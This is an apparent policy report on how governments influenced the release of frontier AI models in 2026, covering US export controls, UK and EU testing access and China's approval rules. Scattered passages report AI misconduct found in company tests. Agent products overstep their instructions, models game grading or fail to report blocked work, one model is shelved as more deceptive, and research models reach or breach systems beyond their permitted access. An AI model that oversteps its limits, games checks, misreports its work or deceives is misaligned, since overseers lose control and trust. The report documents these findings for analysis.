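On 29 September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents built on Astra that run continuously, have their own cloud computers and can contact people by email and text message. Officials had already reviewed Astra, but the new product could do damage in new ways. In one of OpenAI's tests, a dot had to work through a series of tasks with different permissions. It moderately overstepped its instructions in 8.6 percent of runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7 percent of runs with ten, though none had severe consequences. The framework, as sources described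 it in August, covers models, so a company may be able to launch a product like this without another review.

### Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's later models

Much less is known about the government's part in the other big launches of the autumn.

| Model | Known testing before release | First users | Government influence on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No UK AISI test; US government testing not established | Selected US organisations | None reported |
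| Gemini 4 Argon | Google's own tests; government testing not established | Not established | None reported |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Government testing not established | Not established | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Government testing not established | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists | None reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's own tests; government testing not established | Not established | None reported |

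All three companies have testing agreements with CAISSI, and in July Anthropic promised officials expanded early access. CAISSI quite likely tested some of these models, but the agreements do not show that any particular test took place, and CAISSI no longer publishes its reports.

The limit on Mythos 5.1 looks the most like a government decision. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that only selected US organisations could use the model at first and that British testers were to receive it later. In late June, Lutnick had similarly limited Mythos 5 to listed US organisations, but he withdrew that restriction on 30 June, and there is no report of a new one. eWeek links the limit on Mythos 5.1 to how sensitive the model's abilities are. Anthropic may have chosen the limit alone, or agreed it with officials under its July promise to work with them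 on how to release future models.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access for cyber defenders and life scientists. Trump's June order set up a test of hacking ability only, so it gives officials no clear role in deciding which biologists can use a model. Anthropic's vetting of life scientists seems to be a company policy that goes further than the order.

Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring when testers tempted it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, they more often failed to mention that a problem such as a missing file had blocked their work.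 These are the companies' own findings and do not show what officials did.

### Releases that companies held back

On 22 September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the GPT-6 family. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the follow-up to Astra, which it had intended to release in October. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the decision was a response to security concerns. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

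At the same time, OpenAI was dealing with another failure, in which a research model had gained limited internet access. In response, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the pause and a new rule that a model must pass a review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November under these stricter requirements.

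On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic was delaying its latest model by six weeks and limiting how its own employees could use it. His main reason was that the classifiers meant to stop misuse "were not yet at the standard" needed for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The six weeks would end on 11 January 2027, but Amodei said Anthropic could wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.

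Anthropic also gave outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to that of its employees. It planned to try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones. That matters because a model can do harm before any customer has it, as the Hugging Face break-in had shown.

The June dispute between Anthropic and the government was also about classifiers. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 because it considered the safeguards strong and the reported jailbreak minor. In November it held back a model because it found its own classifiers too weak. That decision does not mean officials were right in June, since the new model was more capable and needed better protection. But Anthropic had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to fix the classifiers before launch, because Lutnick had warned in his June letter that he could impose controls again.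 Nothing in Johnson's account suggests that officials asked for the delay.

Anthropic's decision also partly reversed an earlier one. In February it had dropped a commitment to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. The November delay was narrower than that commitment, because it affected the use and release of models Anthropic had already trained. Amodei hoped other companies would follow, and he wanted a law on pausing training. Johnson noted that Amodei did not promise to hold back alone while competitors overtook Anthropic.

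These delays make it hard to judge government influence from launch dates. A model may be weeks late because it failed a company's own test, but a company may also make its tests stricter because it expects officials to look at the results. The companies gave specific technical reasons for delaying GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's model, and there is no public evidence of a government request in either case.

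### The cryptography findings of December

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

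The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both nevertheless brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, also saw no immediate threat but confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

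The US government reportedly wanted more than advance notice. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) says the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause, but the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping others develop new attacks.

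The six-level scale applies to launches, but these officials were concerned with what researchers could investigate and whom they could tell. If the Times's report is accurate, the agency's approach resembled a request about a launch but came much earlier, before there was a product to release.

Anthropic had handled a similar discovery differently in July. With one researcher's help, Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and Anthropic published the work in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publication put no existing system at risk. The December findings concern algorithms that people rely on and that take time to replace. Anyone who learned the methods in the meantime could attack systems that had not yet switched.

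That is a good reason to keep the methods secret for a while, but a weaker one for stopping the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The agency also has conflicting interests, because it helps protect American networks but also breaks foreign codes, and a weakness is most useful for codebreaking while few others know about it.

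## How other governments responded

Other governments had little control over the launches of 2026, because most of the models that worried them came from American companies. They could ask for early access, and several got it, though the European Union had to negotiate for months. No foreign government is known to have changed a launch date. Britain was the most involved, since its testers examined many of the models before release. But in September, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to send Britain new models until American officials had tested them.

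### Central banks and Mythos Preview

Bank supervisors were among the first foreign officials to react to Mythos Preview. Banks often run decades-old systems alongside cloud services, and many depend on the same few cloud providers. According to The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic’s Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026), an attack on one of those providers could therefore spread through the whole financial system.

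Finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington the week after Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April, for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They had expected to talk about the Middle East and government debt, but according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), the model dominated their discussions. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she did not think any governance framework existed for such models.

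PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* reports that G7 finance chiefs discussed on 15 April whether AI needed an international framework, but that the next steps were unclear. Several European officials were urging their American counterparts to share information about Mythos, which most European regulators and companies could not test. Executives at a large European bank and at a company that runs financial infrastructure said they had not yet had the chance to test it.

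Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 economies. Retail Banker International, citing the Financial Times, reported that he had asked Anthropic to brief the board's members on the weaknesses the model had found, and that the company had agreed. A finance ministry could learn from a briefing what to worry about, but it still could not use the model to check its own country's systems.

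Several financial regulators focused on the companies they supervised. The ECB prepared to ask banks how ready they were for AI-assisted attacks, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). The Bank of England scheduled meetings with the financial industry, and Australia's markets regulator said it was monitoring Anthropic's model and expected financial firms to protect their customers.

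The ECB went furthest. On 7 July it wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's most important banks, asking for plans to counter AI-enabled attacks. The plans were due by 31 October and had to cover both immediate priorities and longer-term work, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). The ECB relied on an existing EU law on how financial firms manage technology risks. Canepa's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reported that the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England took a softer line in comments the same day as the letter.

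The ECB's letter changed policy, but only for the likely victims of an attack. The ECB has no authority over Anthropic, so it could not influence who got the model or when.

### Asking for a copy

Anthropic at first shared Mythos Preview with only one country outside the United States, Britain, according to Index.vn's *Anthropic's Mythos AI disrupts central banks and governments worldwide*. British financial institutions got access later in the spring.

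Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, wanted Europe to officially request access to Anthropic's Mythos. In The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026), a Reuters interview published on 29 April, board member Michael Theurer said the European Commission and national governments should approach "the company — or rather the United States". He was right to correct himself, since the White House's objection to Anthropic's wider rollout became public that same day.

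The European Commission, the EU's executive, held four or five meetings with Anthropic that made little progress, according to The Next Web. In May, OpenAI was in talks to give the Commission access to one of its own models, which could find and exploit software flaws. In *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, LaCasse wrote that competitors were positioning themselves as alternatives to Anthropic.

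European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco on 28 May to press Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, as Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported in advance. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

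The Commission's lobbying probably changed who could receive the model. OpenAI's offer may have helped by giving Anthropic a commercial reason to agree, though no one has reported this. Anthropic's agreement did not give ENISA immediate access. Anthropic and the EU spent the summer negotiating what ENISA could do with the model, and in the meantime the US government cut off all foreign users.

### The June shutdown abroad

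The export-control order of 12 June made no exception for allies. Because Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, foreign and American customers at first lost the same access. That changed on 26 June, when the Commerce Department let a specified set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again.

Two days after the order, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* that the Commission was assessing what the order meant for European users. The Commission described security as a shared concern and objected to discrimination against partners. Britain and the EU both lobbied for exemptions, according to Chandler (2026) in *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. The Next Web (2026) reported that the British prime minister's office raised the matter with the White House, which replied that there was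 "zero chance" of an exemption.

On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to have both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). British testers had therefore helped to make Fable 5 safer, yet three days after its launch the British public could not use it. Another speaker in the debate complained that the White House had gone from no AI regulation "to 100% control".

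Accounts differ on what happened to ENISA. The Next Web listed it among the organisations that lost access in June. But Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes negotiations that began in late May and ended only in September. The Next Web's article also says ENISA and Anthropic were still in talks days before the order. ENISA had probably accepted an invitation but not started work.

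The effect on other foreign members of Project Glasswing is also uncertain. The order named only the two newer models, so some members may have kept access to Mythos Preview.

There is no sign that the allies' objections changed the order's terms or shortened the shutdown. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he cited commitments Anthropic had made to the US government. Techzine reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations even after that date.

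### Whether the shutdown changed spending

The order changed the political argument. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described how, within days, there was a rush of interest in "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should be able to run important AI services on models and computers that no foreign government can switch off.

Three politicians who otherwise agree on little took up the issue: the French centrist Gabriel Attal, the French nationalist Jordan Bardella and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). French leaders wanted their government to speed up support for Mistral, a French developer that The Next Web called the EU's only serious contender at the frontier. The same debate was reviving in India, according to Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026)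 in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, commented on the restrictions on 14 June. New Space Economy's *Why Does the Anthropic Restriction Make Sovereign AI Harder to Ignore* (2026) linked his remarks to a policy of diversification, in which a country avoids depending on a single supplier. The article recommended cheaper precautions than building a national frontier model, such as testing a replacement in advance and planning how to move work to it. The replacement could be a downloaded open-weight model.

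Government spending prompted by the order is harder to find. In the Lords debate, the British minister cited £1.6 billion for sovereign AI, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. But the minister spoke four days after the shutdown and described the investment as already under way. The investment is evidence that Britain was worried about dependence before June, but it doesn't show that the order increased British spending.

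The clearer results were administrative. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Financial Times reported in August that Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. The Commission and ENISA were preparing a European blueprint for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. Europe had wanted better access since April, so the shutdown was at most one of the reasons for the blueprint.

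### Britain loses its place in the queue

UK AISI relies on voluntary agreements for early access to models, and the British government usually refuses to say which models the institute has. In January an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google had given it for Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This policy makes it hard for the public to notice when a company stops cooperating.

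On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, only to approved American organisations. UK AISI did not receive it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

British officials worried about both national security and the economy, according to Minval Politika's account of the Financial Times report. A government source said officials feared a new pattern in which UK AISI no longer saw the most advanced models. Officials also worried that British companies could fall behind if they got new models later than their American competitors. Some already suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request, but they had no confirmation.

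The government was calmer in public. The Cabinet Office pointed out that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported that when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in Parliament on 9 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but added that it could also help keep the country safer.

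The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He also stressed that his staff still received some of the world's most capable models early, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not explained its decision to limit access to the institute. This is compatible with the letter, because Anthropic could have said who had the model without saying why.

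### The White House request

A likely explanation is that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, as Politico reported on 24 September. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

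A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The security argument has some force. A model skilled at hacking can find flaws in American systems, and UK AISI often works with versions whose safeguards the company has weakened. Giving American defenders access first gives them time to fix those flaws. But the British had tested Mythos Preview and Fable 5 before release, and there are no reports that this harmed American security. The US government also had something to lose, since without the British tests GPT-5.6 might have reached the American public with more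 weaknesses in its safeguards.

It is difficult to check whether the policy covered every model. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September, which would fit the policy if American officials had tested it first. In that case, the request was about the order of testing, and the British could still see a model before release. But the order matters a great deal when time is short. If Larch, the hypothetical company, gave American officials a model for 30 days and launched it on the 31st, the British would have no time to test it. UK AISI had already been unable to finish some of its work on Astra.

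The request also helps explain the launch of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to give the model to more partners at home and abroad, and Politico reported that the company appeared to have complied with the request. The date of the request is not public, so it may have come after 1 September. Still, a company that needs to coordinate with officials before adding foreign partners has probably given them some influence over which partners it adds. This launch most likely reached the "request" level on the six-level scale, although nobody has reported that the government influenced its date.

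### Access restored in October

Politico's report came at an awkward time for Burnham, who had met President Trump at the United Nations in New York two days earlier and had used the trip to propose a leading international role for UK AISI. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Narayan, now AI minister and attending cabinet, confirmed the next day that the institute had access to the latest generation of models.

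NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives talked. Neither account covers what, if anything, Britain offered in return.

Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His mention of it is weak evidence about the dispute, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1, or whether it began testing Gemini 4 Argon before Google released it. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

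British lobbying seems to have changed who can test American models before launch. No other foreign government is known to have done this on the same scale. The access is still voluntary, and the White House can make the same request again.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU has the legal powers that Britain lacks, but it can use them only at a later stage. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based.

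The act's strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's reporting order. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example fell just under Biden's threshold, but its training would take about nine times the European threshold.

The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to send the Commission a safety report by launch. Unlike the American framework of August 2026, the act does not exempt open-weight models from these duties if they pose systemic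 risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself under Article 92. It can do so in two situations:

- The developer's documents are not enough to show whether it is following the law.
- The Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

The European Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to a model through an API or its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

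None of this requires a developer to wait for permission, so the European system is closer to American car regulation than to drug approval. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) describes the Commission's evaluation powers as "post-market powers rather than gates". Larch could notify the Commission, finish its own tests and launch in Paris on 1 March without hearing back. On the six-level scale, the launch would count only as notice unless the Commission later found the model dangerous and ordered its withdrawal, which would count as an order.

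No evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known. European officials have instead obtained models by asking for them. On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

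| Model | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Before release | Offered in late May |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Before release | Mythos 5, by 10 September |
| GPT-5.6 | Before the public launch | The Cyber version, by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release | By 10 September, a week after launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not at launch | Not by 10 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By 12 October | Not reported |

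Mythos 5.1 also shows a limit of the EU's powers. The AI Act applies to models on the European market, and Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission probably could not have used Article 92 to demand access to it. The Act is therefore least useful for models that an American company or the US government keeps within the United States, which are the ones that most worry European security officials.

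### China's approval before release

China has required companies to clear chatbots with the authorities since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. This was long before the US government began reviewing frontier models. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies wait for the regulator's approval before opening a chatbot to the public. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, after receiving approval.

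A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Many of the risks concern political content, such as attacks on the socialist system. Others include discrimination and privacy violations.

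These rules belong at the top of the six-level scale, because a company that ignores them breaks the law. But they are designed mainly to control what a chatbot tells the Chinese public, so a model could pass even if it were extremely good at hacking. They also exclude developers that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a company that only publishes weights for others to download may not need approval.

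The American restrictions of June had little direct effect on China's release system. Anthropic did not offer its models in China, so the order took no authorised service away from Chinese customers. China is not publicly known to have changed its release rules in response.

### Burnham's plan for the G20

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous point, because models might soon build better models without human involvement. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the main aims:

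- Humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and promised that the institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. This could help governments that have no testers of their own, but they would still need the models. Britain cannot promise to share those, because American companies decide whether to provide them and the White House can object.

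The plan creates no new duty for developers. Burnham asked them to be transparent and to work with the institute, although some British politicians want him to regulate American companies more strictly. Trump's support is doubtful. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, quotes a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Burnham hopes to have the compact signed at a summit in November 2027.

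## Which launches governments had a part in, and which they did not

Seven of the 27 launches from April to November had a documented government role, and in four of those seven, officials went further than testing. That is a smaller share than the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* suggested just after Fable 5 returned in July, when it predicted that government involvement would be "the norm for future releases by frontier developers". Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 made headlines because the government had stepped in, so they are a poor guide to how frontier models usually reach the public.

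### The count

The count starts with Mythos Preview on 7 April. It covers the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, plus one flagship open-weight model from each of four leading Chinese developers. It leaves out smaller models and versions made for a single field. Two products built on the same underlying model, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, count as one launch. After mid-October, the count includes only a few of the best-known launches.

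A list starting in January would also include models released before the first known American objection to a model's rollout, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which TeamDay's *The Most Packed Month in AI History* dates to 19 February. Most of the dates below come from DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), a running record of model releases. A model counts as generally available once any paying customer can use it. "Not established" and "none documented" do not rule out government involvement.

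| Model | Launch in 2026 | First recipients | Days to general availability | Government testing before release | Highest level documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | Customers | 0 | US government had early access | Testing, probably |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 companies | 13 | CAISI and UK AISI | Say over recipients |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Selected organisations | 5 | US government and UK AISI | Testing |
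| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Not established | Not established | Not established | None documented |
| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations | Restricted | UK AISI | Request |
| Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 | 16 April, 28 May, 24 July, 22 September | Customers | 0 | Not established | None documented |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Customers (Fable), partners (Mythos) | 0 for Fable | US government and UK AISI | Order |
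| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Customers (Fable), US organisations (Mythos) | 0 for Fable | Mythos: not UK AISI; US testing not established | Request, probably |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | Vetted users (Mythos); Fable not established | Not established | Not established | None documented |
| **Google** | | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Selected cyber defenders | 13 | Google joined the US process; UK AISI had access by 12 October | Testing |
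| Gemini 4 Neon | November | Not established | Not established | Not established | None documented |
| **Meta** | | | | | |
| Muse Spark, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 | 8 April, 9 July, 5 August, 2 September | The public or customers | 0, except the strongest setting of 1.3 | Not established | None documented |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Not established | Not established | Not established | None documented |
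| **xAI** | | | | | |
| Grok 4.3 | 17 April | Subscribers to a $300-a-month plan | Not established | Not established | None documented |
| Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | 8 July, 12 August, 21 September | Customers | 0 | Not established | None documented |
| **Chinese developers** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | Anyone | 0 | Not established | None documented |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July | Customers; weights due 27 July | 0 | Not established | None documented |
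| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 19 July | Users of two Alibaba services | 15 | Not established | None documented |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August | Customers; weights on 28 August | 0 | Not established | None documented |

Seven of the 27 launches had a documented government role, and the other 20 had none. At its strongest, that role was an order in one launch, a say over who received the model in another, a request in two, and testing in three.

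The count of 7 tested models could be far too low. Ten of those 20 models came from companies that already had a testing agreement with the US government, and if officials tested all ten, the count would rise to 17. Government requests can also stay private. The one that probably affected Mythos 5.1 became public 23 days after the launch.

Documented government involvement fell from four of the nine launches before July to three of the 18 since, contrary to the Center for AI Safety's prediction. But CAISI stopped publishing its reports during the summer, so officials may have tested as many models as before and told the public about fewer.

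Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon, one of the three launches from the later period, to members of its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the program as early access for defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Google said that safety required a phased release and that it was still adjusting the model's guardrails in response to early testers. Developers and paying subscribers got Argon on 13 October, but free users still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

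### Grok, Muse and the smaller models

xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July after a private beta. The company had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, so a government test is plausible. Herald Business wrote in June that xAI had already submitted its latest model. That is weak evidence, because the same article wrongly described the 30-day review as compulsory, and NIST had announced only an agreement.

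A developer would most naturally disclose a government test in its launch report. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reports an argument by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by publishing no transparency report with Grok 4.5. The newsletter describes Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as months behind the best models, which would give officials less reason to intervene.

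That explanation works less well for Grok 4.6, which came out five weeks later. It scored 61 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below Fable 5. However, the index is a poor measure of hacking skill, and DemandSphere lists no hacking test results for Grok 4.6.

Meta launched the first Muse Spark the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark's benchmark results as competitive but not dominant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 20 days after the launch, concluded under the company's own safety framework that the remaining catastrophic risk was acceptable.

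Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 reached the public. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported Meta's claim that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Muse Spark 1.1 also had early users, but they were ordinary beta testers. Willison wrote that he had used a few days of preview access to build a plug-in for the model (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026).

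On 23 June Reuters relayed a New York Times report that the administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models for voluntary review. Meta was then the only major American developer without an agreement. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the company hoped to sign one soon, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was among the companies that accepted the unpublished framework in August. Officials were asking for a testing agreement, not a change to a particular release, so the emails do not raise any Muse launch to the request level.

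Meta, too, held back part of a release in September. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September but kept the "max reasoning" version for additional safety testing, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Axios did not name the testers. Only some of Meta's partners could use that version, which ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. Axios also reported that a Meta model had breached another company during testing, after a contractor gave it internet access. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company had not yet needed to pause any work.

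Meta launched Muse Wonder and its larger version, Muse Wonder Full, in October, calling them its most capable models to date (Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026)). The blogger Zvi thought the benchmark results were excellent but suspiciously presented. There is no confirmed government test of Muse Wonder and no report of an official objection.

The leading companies also released many models less capable than their best, usually to all customers at once. One of these, Claude Opus 5, is in the table as the flagship of its own line. Anthropic sold it at half Fable 5's price and reported that it scored within 0.5 percent of Fable 5 on one coding test. It went on general release on 24 July, less than four weeks after the government had lifted its controls on Fable 5.

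On 2 September, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash to paying subscribers but limited Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version for security work, to governments and trusted partners, according to Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and Cyber Variant*. GPT-5.6 is the main exception to this kind of split, since its preview also restricted the two cheaper models in the family.

### Open-weight models from China

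Before a developer publishes an open-weight model, a government can ask for notice, run tests, request a delay or forbid publication. Once the weights are online, none of these steps can change who gets the model. The US government also has little authority over developers in China, and its own framework excludes open-weight models.

Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 as a hosted service from 14 August and published the weights two weeks later, after running its own safety review. Someone could have intervened during those two weeks. The model's licence requires any company with more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months to pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model as a service. This gives Z.ai a legal claim over some large users, but Z.ai cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

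American officials did test an earlier model in the series, GLM-5.2. CAISI published its assessment on 8 July, 25 days after the model came out, so it could warn users but not affect the release.

Chinese officials are better placed to stop a Chinese release. In July, Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign use of China's best models, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The table excludes approvals under China's existing chatbot rules.

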